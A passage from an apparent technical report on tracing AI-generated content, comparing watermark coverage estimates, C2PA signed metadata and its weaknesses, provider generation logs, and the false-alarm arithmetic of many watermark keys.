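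Han and Hashimoto tested the scheme with four small open-weight models by mixing marked and unmarked model output in known proportions. With 2,000 short web texts and ε at 1, the estimates were off by less than half a point on average. Individual estimates varied more, with nine in ten falling within roughly seven points either side. Raising ε to 3, which protects users less, narrowed that range to about three points. For a single class's worth of work, 100 essays on one prompt with ε at 2, the typical error was about 11 points. Results were worse for code, because the model often has little choice in what to write and so the colours no longer average out.

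An estimate that is off by seven points is tolerable when the true share is 50% but useless when it is 2%. The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so a platform with 200,000 texts could cut it to about a tenth. Editing is a larger weakness, because the colour belongs to the exact sequence of tokens, and changing one word gives the text a new, even chance of being green or red. An edited text therefore counts as unmarked, and if users edit half of the marked texts, the estimate halves. Generation also takes more computation, at about 1.5 attempts per answer when ε is 1. Han and Hashimoto hope that users will stop evading a watermark that cannot expose them, but their experiments measure accuracy and do not test this.

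### From the marked share to the AI share

Both methods estimate q, the share of a platform's content that carries a findable mark. The share made by AI is q / C, where C is coverage, the share of AI-made content that carries a findable mark. If 12% of the content is marked and coverage is 40%, AI made 30% of it.

The division gives the true total only if C is known. If coverage could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the same 12% could mean an AI share anywhere from 60% down to 20%. If all we know about C is that it can't exceed 100%, we can conclude only that AI helped produce at least 12% of the content. Even that lower bound holds only after subtracting false positives and allowing for sampling error, and it includes text that people wrote and a model only translated or polished.

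Trends in the marked share are also an unreliable measure of AI content. In the table of chatbot text, worldwide marking by OpenAI would raise coverage from 21% to 44%. A platform tracking the marked share would see it roughly double with no increase in AI posts. If users switched to unmarked tools, the marked share would fall while AI content stayed the same or grew.

C is hard to find because the s terms are shares of the AI content on that particular platform, and watermarks cannot measure the share from suppliers who add none. Companies could publish m, the fraction of output they mark, but that would not supply the s terms. Susser and colleagues say that wastewater measurements, unlike watermarks, need an independent source of truth, but watermarks also need one for estimating coverage. A platform could anonymously survey a random sample of its users about which tools they had used,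 or it could use outside figures, such as shares of website visits, though these may not match the shares on its own platform.

Market concentration makes it easier to estimate how much text AI made, because disclosures from a few companies cover most of the market. Suppose ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude marked all their text and detectors found half of the marks. Those three have 88.4% of visits, so detectors would catch at least 44% of AI text, and at most 50% if everyone else marked too. If detectors then found marks on 12% of a platform's text, AI would have made between 24% and 27% of it. If the same three companies had only half of the market, detectors could catch anywhere from 25% to 50% of AI text, and the estimate would run from 24% to 48%. The narrower range would require all three companies to publish how much of their output goes unmarked, and none of them does so now.

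## Signed metadata: one checker for many signers, and none for those who do not sign

A newspaper that wants to trace chatbot text needs access to each company's detector. Signed metadata avoids this problem because anyone can check any company's signature with the same free software, so the number of companies that sign makes little difference to the person checking. However, the metadata is easily removed from a file, and a model running on someone's own computer has no safe way to sign its output.

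### From the image generator to the checker

Suppose a small company's service generates the image of the flooded street. To follow the C2PA standard, its software first records how it made the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three entries: the action ("created"), the software (the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion XL), and a source type that C2PA reserves for the output of trained algorithms. C2PA calls such statements assertions and the whole record a manifest.

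The software then computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes, and stores it in the manifest. A manifest copied onto another picture therefore fails the check. The original picture also fails after recompression or a change of format, even if it looks the same.

Next, the company signs the manifest with its private key and includes a certificate from a certification authority confirming whose key it is. C2PA keeps a public list of authorities it trusts, and a checker has to trace each certificate back to that list, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source C2PA tools. Before an authority issues a certificate, the signing software must go through a programme that C2PA launched in June 2025 and describes as a conformance and security evaluation. Golaszewski, Krawetz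 and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examines the source code.

A checker recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, traces the certificate and displays the assertions. When The Washington Post checked a video from OpenAI's Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". This shows that OpenAI signed those assertions and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. C2PA does not require anyone to verify them, as Fritz (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission.

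Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, released in early 2026, added support for live video and plain text documents, and version 2.4 followed in April. Anthropic still relies on a watermark for text and attaches Content Credentials only to files. In February, C2PA reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates, but these include organisations, such as chipmakers and news agencies, that don't run a generator. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 18% of AI image generators had adopted C2PA-style labels.

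### What each new signer adds

The certificate is stored in the file, so a checker can read a signature from a company its user has never heard of. Adding signers doesn't add false alarms, because an ordinary photograph cannot carry a valid OpenAI signature by chance. IPTC notes that fact-checkers looking for watermarks, by contrast, have to upload an image to each provider's system in turn. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies that generate media, and seven appeared to have none. If those seven signed their files, the open checker could read the signatures.

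Fritz says that the certificates needed for signing can be expensive and that the metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes, which is sometimes more than the content itself. Small companies can outsource much of the technical work. The EU Code of Practice lets specialist firms supply the marking, although Bontcheva and colleagues leave the legal responsibility with the provider. Companies can also buy certificates on the open market. In *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, the certification authority SSL.com names the image-authentication firm Truepic among its customers. But if a shared service signs under its own name, the certificate identifies the service, and a checker has to rely on the assertions to learn whose model made the picture.

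Fritz also describes a cheaper alternative called SEAL, in which a signer publishes its public key in the internet's domain name system. Anyone with a web domain could sign without buying a certificate, but nobody would have vetted the signer, so a valid signature would show only which domain it came from.

Each signer also has a key that somebody might steal or misuse. If each signer independently has a 1% chance of this in a year, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% with ten signers and 95% with 300. Revoking a certificate goes from an emergency with a few signers to a routine event with hundreds, and checkers have to handle it reliably.

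Nikon had to revoke certificates in 2025. On 27 August it released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. By 4 September it had confirmed a flaw that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from an uncertified camera, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost the credentials on everything they had signed.

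Horshack's forged pictures still passed after the revocation because checking tools did not, by default, look up whether a certificate had been revoked. The pictures failed only when someone forced that check. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. When they returned to the case in 2026, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on the AI image as valid and another checker reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows is a live query about the certificate's status. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids them.

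The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, also replaced timestamps without breaking the signature. They found that a signed picture from an Arizona government pilot project had become unverifiable within a year. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Team member Neal Krawetz created SEAL, a competing design, but the Nikon result agrees with PetaPixel's independent reporting.

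These flaws matter less when a record discloses AI use. Such a record is probably right, because few people would steal a signing key to label their own picture as AI-made. People have more reason to forge a record that certifies a picture as a real photograph, or one that labels a real picture as AI-made to discredit it.

### Signing on the user's own computer

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the signing key there. If forty hosts offer the same open-weight model, each can get its own certificate, and one checker can read the signed files from all of them. The software around the model determines whether a file carries a signed record. Anthropic, for example, adds Content Credentials only on platforms that offer Claude's file-creation features. Google's cloud is not on its list of those platforms, though Anthropic's text watermark still works there.

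Suppose the developer of an image model releases a program that runs it on a home computer. To sign pictures without contacting a server, the program needs a private key on that computer. The user can find the key in the program's files or memory and then sign anything in the developer's name, such as a real photograph of a politician falsely labeled as AI-generated. If every copy of the program contains the same key, the developer can stop this only by revoking the certificate, which also invalidates the pictures of everyone else who uses the program.

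Giving each copy its own key would confine the damage to one user, but an authority would have to issue certificates to an unknown number of anonymous people. The program could instead send each picture's hash to the developer's server for signing. That protects the key, but the server has no way to check whether the hash belongs to a generated image or a holiday photo. A secure chip in the user's computer would have the same weakness, because it would sign whatever a modified program gave it. All three designs also depend on the user wanting a signature, since people who run an open-weight model at home can skip the signing step.

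When a signatory's program runs on a user's home computer, the EU Code exempts it from the key-security rule but keeps the commitment to sign, so the program may attach a signature that the user could forge.

In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that ordinary offline devices cannot produce high-confidence records, and they expect more and more content to come from such devices. Since version 2.3, C2PA has allowed certificates to reflect how secure the signing environment was. Young and colleagues want checkers to present low-security signatures in a way that discourages people from relying on them too much. A low-security record would still help a platform label AI images posted in good faith, but it would be poor evidence against a photographer who insists that a picture is real.

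### What happens to the record after upload

Most people see pictures on social media, so a record helps them only if it survives the upload or the platform reads it and adds a label. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a video made with Sora to eight platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

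Indicator tested labelling on a larger scale in October 2025, when it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

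Incompatible formats explain many of the failures. IPTC reports that OpenAI and Google put the AI disclosure in a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the standard, while Meta puts it in an unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's disclosures but could not read Google's more complex manifests. These were the two best platforms, yet neither could read every supplier's disclosure, even though there were only three suppliers, all large and all members of C2PA's steering committee.

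These gaps reduce the share of AI images a platform can label. In the earlier estimate, OpenAI makes 60% of AI images, Google 20% and many small suppliers the rest. If only the two large companies sign, and sign everything, a platform that reads both formats can label 80% of AI images, while one that reads only OpenAI's can label 60%. Updating the second platform's software to read Google's format would add as much coverage there as persuading all the small suppliers to sign.

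The figures may have improved since March. OpenAI passed the conformance programme in May, which should make its records easier for platforms to read, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and, where feasible, keep such records. A law like that can do a lot because social media uploads are also concentrated in a few companies, but it can't help with screenshots.

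Young and colleagues propose recovering a lost manifest with a watermark that carries an identification number. A checker reads the number from the pixels and uses it to look up a stored copy. They count a manifest recovered this way as a high-confidence result, as they do an intact one. However, this method reintroduces the problem that signatures had avoided, since the checker needs a detector for that watermark and has to know whose store holds the copy. Young and colleagues leave open whether the industry should gather the stores in one place or link separate ones.

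### Valid records on AI images

C2PA verifies the signature but not whether the assertions are true, so an AI image can carry a valid record that doesn't mention AI. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and added an invisible watermark from Meta. They then signed the images with a manifest that listed only an edit in a photo editor. It omitted the source type, as the standard permits. The signature check passed, and the watermark detector identified the same files as AI-made. They knew of no deployed checker that compared the two results.

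The researchers built a checker and tested it on 3,500 files, including some they had recompressed, cropped or degraded as a screenshot would. It sorted every file correctly. Real cases would be harder, because the researchers knew which watermark to look for and nobody tried to remove it. They also issued the certificates themselves, and a checker that uses C2PA's trust list would reject those as untrusted. A forger would instead need an approved editing program that signs a picture without recording where it came from.

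*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats a mismatch as a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because a designer might brighten a downloaded AI picture in good faith. The comparison works only if the model's supplier added a watermark and the checker has the detector for it. If the supplier adds none, nothing contradicts a manifest that omits the AI step, and the image looks like an authentic photograph with a valid record.

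Young and colleagues also worry about the reverse trick, in which someone makes a tiny AI edit to a real photograph so that a checker reports AI involvement. They suggest that checkers show where in the picture the edit occurred. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the rest. That would reduce mistakes, but many more people would see no result.

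### Signing genuine photographs instead

Another approach is for cameras to sign real photographs as they are taken, so that viewers look for proof that a picture is genuine. The number of AI suppliers then hardly matters, because someone running a model at home can leave out a watermark but can't get a camera's signature without defeating the camera's safeguards, as Horshack did. Phone and camera makers have to cooperate instead. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and Nikon, Canon, Sony and Google have since released models with it.

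Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. The camera sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can alter it. Apple's servers then develop this signed "digital negative" into a viewable picture, without Apple being able to see it. Two cryptographic timestamps, one from before the capture and one from after, show that the photograph was taken between those two times. Apple criticises C2PA-based cameras for signing a picture only after the device has processed it, which gives an attacker a chance to substitute other pixels.

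A sensor can still photograph a screen showing an AI image. Developers raised this objection to Apple's design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony claims in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its technology can verify that the subject was three-dimensional, but the service covers only still pictures.

Editing also causes difficulty, because even a crop changes the bytes that the signature protects. C2PA therefore lets each editing program add its own signed entry, so that a viewer can follow the history. Apple objects that a failure anywhere in that chain of entries would go unnoticed. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of captured and synthetic material, and a camera signature can authenticate only the captured part.

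Signing can also expose photographers. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech. Apple designed its system so that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, and Apple can revoke a fraudulent picture without identifying who took it. InfoQ reports that critics were uneasy that this anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature but raises unanswered questions. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

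Signing takes years to spread, because people keep old phones and the new features are optional. While few cameras sign their pictures, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is AI-made. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and 700 are genuine, that none of the AI-made pictures are signed, and that signatures survive the upload. If 5% of the genuine pictures are signed, 965 pictures are unsigned, and 31% of those are AI-made, barely more than the 30% in the whole pool. If 90% of the genuine pictures are signed, 370 pictures are unsigned, and 81% of those are AI-made.

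The second result helps a viewer but hurts the people who took the other 70 unsigned pictures, which are genuine. They may have old phones or may have left signing off for safety. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata alone can lower trust in a picture. That suspicion becomes more reasonable as signing works better for everyone else.

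## Generation logs: checking content against what providers have produced

A screenshot destroys a signed record but doesn't affect the copy or fingerprint in a provider's generation log. Someone who wants to check an image or a paragraph sends it to the provider, whose software finds the closest stored entry and scores how similar the two are. If the score passes a threshold the provider has chosen, the software reports a match.

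### Exact, perceptual and semantic matching

The simplest log stores an exact hash of each output, as a C2PA manifest does. False matches practically never happen, but the search fails once someone has resaved the picture or corrected a typo in the text.

A perceptual hash changes little when an image or sound is slightly altered. Software might shrink a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then write a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A compressed copy differs from the original in a few of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture differs in about half. The threshold is the largest number of differing digits that still counts as a match. Similar methods for sound record which frequencies are strongest at each moment.

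Rewording a paragraph changes most of its words but not its meaning. Semantic matching therefore turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Another method compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed logs as a defence against people who reword AI text to avoid detection. They built a paraphrasing model and ran it on answers of about 300 tokens from three language models, including GPT-2 XL, setting every detector to flag 1% of human text by mistake. Before rewording, a watermark detector caught all the answers from GPT-2 XL. After the heaviest rewording it caught 56%, while a search of a log of 3,000 answers caught 98%.

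The researchers then tested logs of up to 15 million passages that a model had written in the style of Wikipedia or of books from Project Gutenberg. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, the search's detection rate for reworded passages fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. A larger log contains more passages that resemble human writing by chance, so the threshold for a match has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and the search then misses more reworded text.

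Comparing words worked better than comparing meanings throughout, and it still worked well when one log covered several suppliers. In a pooled log of 9,000 answers from all three models, word matching found 94% to 96% of the most heavily reworded answers, compared with 96% to 98% in separate logs.

Short excerpts were much harder to detect. The search found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages cut to 20 tokens, and its detection rate levelled off only at around 50 tokens. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a later test in which accuracy also fell sharply after five rounds of rewording, although it is unclear whether the texts still had their original meaning.

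### What companies have built since

Researchers have done little further work on text logs. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, lists seventeen established watermarking methods for text and one logging method, the 2023 method.

Companies have gone further with images, sound and video. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Sora is here* described an internal search tool that used technical attributes of generated videos to help check whether a clip came from Sora. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) mentions internal reverse-image and audio search tools that trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", building on a system for ChatGPT's images. OpenAI gave no error rates with that claim.

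OpenAI's public checking page looks only for marks, so a ChatGPT image that has lost them gets an inconclusive result even if OpenAI's staff could find the original with their own tools. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, and nobody outside the company can search for the videos people made with it.

### False matches in very large logs

Suppose an unrelated item has a probability q of matching any one stored entry. The chance that it matches none of n entries is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false match is

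1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a trillion and the log has a trillion entries, the chance of a false match is about 63%. Logs could plausibly reach that size. At 3 billion images a week, OpenAI's models alone would fill a trillion-entry log in a little over six years. According to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), the watermark was on more than 180 billion items by October. A log with 180 billion entries would have a 16% chance of a false match at the same q.

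The threshold largely determines q. Suppose each digit of an unrelated picture's 64-digit hash agrees with the stored one half the time. If the provider accepts up to 5 differing digits as a match, q is about one in two trillion. If it accepts up to 10, to catch more heavily edited pictures, q rises to one in 100 million, and an unrelated picture would match about 10,000 entries in a trillion-entry log. Real pictures would produce more false matches, because many of them share a layout, such as a bright sky over dark ground. Providers can reduce the problem with longer hashes.

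For text, the 2023 results allow a rough calculation. A 1% false positive rate with 15 million entries implies a q of about one in 1.5 billion. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had 2 billion visits a month at the time. With one stored answer per visit and the same threshold, a month's log would flag about 74% of human passages. The true rate is probably lower, because the formula treats entries as independent, while false matches would cluster on popular topics. Still, a provider would have to raise the threshold considerably and would miss some reworded text. It would still catch unaltered text, which always gets the highest possible score.

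Searching only part of the log also reduces the chance of a false match. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only the weeks in which students were working on an assignment. If searching a full year's log has a 63% chance of producing a false match, searching a single fortnight has about a 4% chance. A fact-checker who doesn't know when an image was made can't narrow the search this way.

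Storage is a smaller problem than false matches. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output would need 5 terabytes a month, or about one portable hard disk. Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens in one month of 2026. Storing all of them would take about 16,000 terabytes, roughly a sixth of the size Krishna and colleagues gave for Google's search index.

### One log or many

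If ten providers split the trillion entries equally, each holds 100 billion. A search of one log then has a 9.5% chance of a false match, and a search of all ten has the same 63% chance as before. But the person checking now needs ten searches instead of one and has to trust ten companies with the item. A platform that checks a million posts a day would send out ten million searches.

If a hundred providers each set their threshold to flag 1% of human text, and their errors are independent, a human paragraph has a 63% chance of falsely matching at least one log. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each provider would have to flag only about 0.01% of human text, and a small provider has little reason to be that strict unless all of them agree to it.

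Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, to which anyone could submit a text. It would first look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating provider's detection system. The user would submit the text only once, but the number of searches would be the same as if they had gone to each provider separately, and providers would have to agree to take part.

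Checking is easier when a few providers produce most AI content. In the earlier example, one provider produces 91% of AI output, so a single search covers that 91%. That provider also holds a record of nearly everything people have generated with AI.

### Output that nobody logs

When someone runs a model at home, no provider receives the output, so no provider has a log of it to search. The program may save a history on the user's own disk, but the user can delete it and nobody else can query it. This applies to all open-weight models, even if only a few developers make them.

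Third-party hosts could keep logs, but they often promise business customers not to store prompts or outputs. A hospital or law firm may refuse to use a host that doesn't make this promise. Closed-model developers make similar promises to some business customers.

In the first section's hypothetical market, closed models produced 60 of 100 images, hosts produced 30 and home users 10. If the closed providers log everything and the hosts keep their promises not to store images, a search of every log can find at most 60 of the 100. The hosts could still watermark their 30 images without storing any of them.

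### Privacy and retention

Chatbot output often repeats what the user typed, including names, illnesses and legal troubles. Even a search that returns only yes or no can expose some of it. An employer could guess the wording of an employee's resignation letter, search for it and learn that somebody had generated something very similar. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting searches to trusted users, such as college teachers, capping the number of queries and removing private details from the stored text. The cap would also make it harder for evaders to keep rewording a text until the search no longer finds it.

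Checking content also reveals information about the person checking it. Fritz warns that when a company stores C2PA records on its own server, it can see who is checking which content. A provider that searches its logs can see this too, and it usually receives the content as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes uploads to its public SynthID detector once the results are ready but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. The EU Code of Practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires signatories to delete submitted content immediately after the check, although they may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse.

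Storing only fingerprints would protect users better than storing full text. Puccetti considers fingerprints free of the privacy problems of full-text logs, but says identifiable features are hard to extract from text. A provider could store exact hashes, which would find unaltered copies but not reworded ones. The 2023 method needs either the words themselves or a list of numbers that captures their meaning, and a list good enough to match paraphrases also reveals roughly what the text was about.

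Cryptographers have designed private searches in which the server answers a query without learning what it was. In the basic versions, the server has to process every entry for every query, because skipping one would reveal that the searcher was not looking for it. That takes a lot of computation with a trillion entries, and finding near matches is harder than finding exact ones.

Short retention limits the damage from a leak and reduces false matches by shrinking n, but it makes old content untraceable. If checks are spread evenly over the year after an item is generated, a 30-day log covers only about 8% of them.

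Researchers disagree about whether users should be able to delete their entries. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their data. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override such requests for a time, since otherwise a cheat could ask for deletion. Puccetti thinks that storing every output would make the right to erasure impossible to exercise, and that this problem is harder to fix than the difficulty of searching many logs.

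The Code is largely consistent with Puccetti's position. Signatories must give users control over their log entries and delete the entries once they have served their purpose. That is reasonable for the great majority of users, but someone planning a fake can presumably choose not to have it logged. Logs cannot replace the marks that the Code requires, but the drafters accept that logs can supplement those marks and help reduce the cost of detection.

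The Code also limits logs to outputs, which protects users' prompts but rules out one of the 2023 proposals. Krishna and colleagues suggested storing each prompt with its output to help trace essays generated in pieces that are each too short to match reliably. The prompt for each new piece contains the earlier pieces, so storing it provides more text to match.

Planted entries are also harder to spot if the log doesn't store prompts. Anyone can paste a journalist's article into a chatbot and ask for it back word for word, and a search of the log will then match the article to the model. The entry's date helps if the journalist published first, but the output alone doesn't show that the user supplied the text.

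### What logs do better than watermarks

Logging an output doesn't change it, so logging cannot reduce quality and doesn't require any freedom in the choice of words. A provider that stores full outputs can also improve its search later and use the improved search on old content, whereas it cannot add a watermark to text already in circulation.

Logs have the clearest advantage over watermarks on short or predictable text, which has little room for a watermark. A provider can find a 30-word restaurant review in its log if the reviewer posted it unchanged. It can also find a copied block of Python code, a kind of text on which the SynthID text detector did barely better than guessing in tests by Nemecek and colleagues.

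A match in a generation log is weak evidence that AI wrote a text if the text is predictable. Many people write "thank you for your order", or the same three lines of code, without using a model. Models also reproduce famous texts from their training data, so a log may well contain the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the training data, and treat a text found in both the log and the training data as probably memorised.

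## Watermarks added by providers, and the problem of many keys

Only the provider that kept a log can search it, whereas anyone with the right detector can look for a watermark, which stays in the content even after someone pastes a paragraph into an email. But each provider normally has its own secret key, and a detector for one key cannot find a pattern made with another. Someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote the paragraph has to test for every key, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

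### How a key leaves a pattern in text

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally uses a random number to choose among them. In an example from Anthropic, the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarking model instead calculates the number from a secret key and the previous few words. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it.

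The red-green scheme, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, has the simplest arithmetic. As Adobe summarises it, the software splits the possible tokens into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each token. The key and the preceding token determine the split, so the lists change from word to word. The model slightly favours green tokens. The examples here treat each word as one token. Suppose a quarter of the possible words are green each time. A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about 25% of the time, while the watermarked model might use them 40% of the time.

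The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green words. If G of the T words are green, and g is the green share expected by chance, the score is

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green words above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. For a 100-word passage with 40 green words and g = 0.25, z is 15 / 4.33, or about 3.5. If scores follow the bell curve that the formula assumes, about one in 3,800 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

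A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags any passage with a z-score above 2.33. If the model keeps producing 40% green words, the average score reaches 2.33 at about 45 words, so the detector finds about half of the marked passages of that length. Longer passages score higher because the extra green words accumulate faster than chance variation.

The red-green scheme raises the probability of green words above what the model assigned, which can affect the writing. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, avoids this with a tournament. The model draws two candidates from its own probabilities, say "grey" and "overcast". The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Averaged over many contexts, each candidate is equally likely to win, so "grey" appears as often as it would without the watermark. However, when the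 two candidates are different words, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for words in unmarked text. SynthID-Text runs many rounds with fresh scores, and the simplest detector averages the scores over the whole passage. If the model gives one word all the probability, every candidate is that word and the tournament adds no watermark signal.

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly twenty million live Gemini responses, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Anthropic reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in that test showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

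*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's textGrain combines two earlier ideas. Like textGrain, the Gumbel-max scheme preserves the model's probabilities, but its key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so repeated contexts can lead to repetitive text. textGrain keeps some fresh randomness, in an amount set by an "entropy budget", but this makes the watermark harder to detect.

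Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results with a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages of psychology text. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate dropped to 17%.

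One reason for such a steep fall is that textGrain and SynthID-Text both base each token choice on the four preceding tokens. A position keeps its part of the pattern only if its own token and those four are intact. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, about 24% of positions survive (0.75⁵). The red-green scheme depends on only one preceding token, so about 56% would survive.

### Images and audio

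Images have much more room for a watermark than text does, because a picture has millions of pixel values that can change slightly without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system as a pair of neural networks, an encoder that alters the picture and a decoder that looks for the alteration. The system works with any image generator because the encoder alters the picture after it is finished. Audio watermarks similarly make inaudible changes to the sound. Many of these marks also carry a payload, a short string of bits that can identify the model or service that produced the file.

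### What fifty keys cost

False alarms add up across many watermark detectors, as they do across many logs. If fifty providers each use a different key, and each detector independently flags 1% of human-written paragraphs by mistake, about 39% of those paragraphs are flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

To hold the total at 1%, each detector would have to flag only about 0.02% of human texts, which means raising the cut-off for z from 2.33 to 3.54. Marked passages would then have to be about 104 words long, up from about 45, for half of them to be detected. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of keys, again with g at 0.25 and 40% green words in marked text.

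| Keys to test | Human texts flagged if each detector stays at 1% | Words needed to find half of marked texts, with the total held at 1% | Marked 100-word texts found, with the total held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45 | 84% |
| 3 | 3% | 61 | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 80 | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 104 | 47% |
| 300 | 95% | 132 | 32% |

The amount of text needed grows slowly with the number of keys because very high scores rarely occur by chance. Detection with three hundred keys takes only about three times as much text as with one, and with fifty keys the detectors would still find over 99% of unedited 400-word passages. Adding keys mainly makes it harder to detect short texts such as reviews, comments and social media posts. Real watermarks are often weaker than the one in this example, so detecting them would take more words, but the proportions would be similar.

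As with logs, a single provider has little reason to set such a strict cut-off. Someone who queries all fifty detectors would need the underlying scores to correct for this afterwards, so they can't do it if each detector gives only a yes or no, as OpenAI's text detector does.

Many keys also make it harder to tell which provider's model wrote a text. *MarkTune* (2025) tested ten wrong keys on text marked with another key, and each wrong key flagged about 1% of it, the same as for unmarked text. In a market with fifty keys, about 39% of marked texts would therefore also get a false match from at least one other provider's detector. (MarkTune puts its watermark in the model's weights, an approach that the section "Watermarks in models that anyone can download and run" covers.)

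The calculation assumes that each detector flags 1% of human writing, but some keys have higher false positive rates. Dao and colleagues found that for the red-green scheme and two others, about a tenth of keys had rates above 1.5% on ordinary web text. If a red-green key happens to put common word pairs on its green lists, its detector will count too many green tokens in everybody's writing. Using four preceding tokens as context reduces this problem because any given context comes up less often. With textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, at most 4.5% of keys exceeded 1.5% on any dataset. At 4.5%, a market with fifty such keys would still have about a 90% chance of including at least one bad key for that type of text.

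Detectors that set their cut-off from a sample of unmarked text, as Google's probably does, are harder to make stricter. Setting a false positive rate of 0.02% requires a sample of at least about 5,000 passages, and a reliable estimate would take many more. The cut-off also becomes outdated as writing changes. When Dao and colleagues set each key's cut-off on web text from one year and tested it on later years, the false positive rates of the SynthID detector drifted fastest.

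Even two keys can produce many false flags if both detectors are badly calibrated for a type of text. Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, and in the test by Dao and colleagues described earlier, the SynthID detector flagged over a third of unmarked Python files. If both companies' detectors had that error rate and erred independently, more than half of unmarked Python files would get at least one false flag. If both detectors flagged the same files, the share would stay at about a third. Neither company has published the details of its production detector, so the real rates could be much lower.

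A market with many keys probably also has many small providers. Flags for their watermarks are less reliable in a mixed pool, as the coverage arithmetic showed. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of a million documents carry the mark, and a false positive rate of only 0.1% produces more false flags than correct ones.

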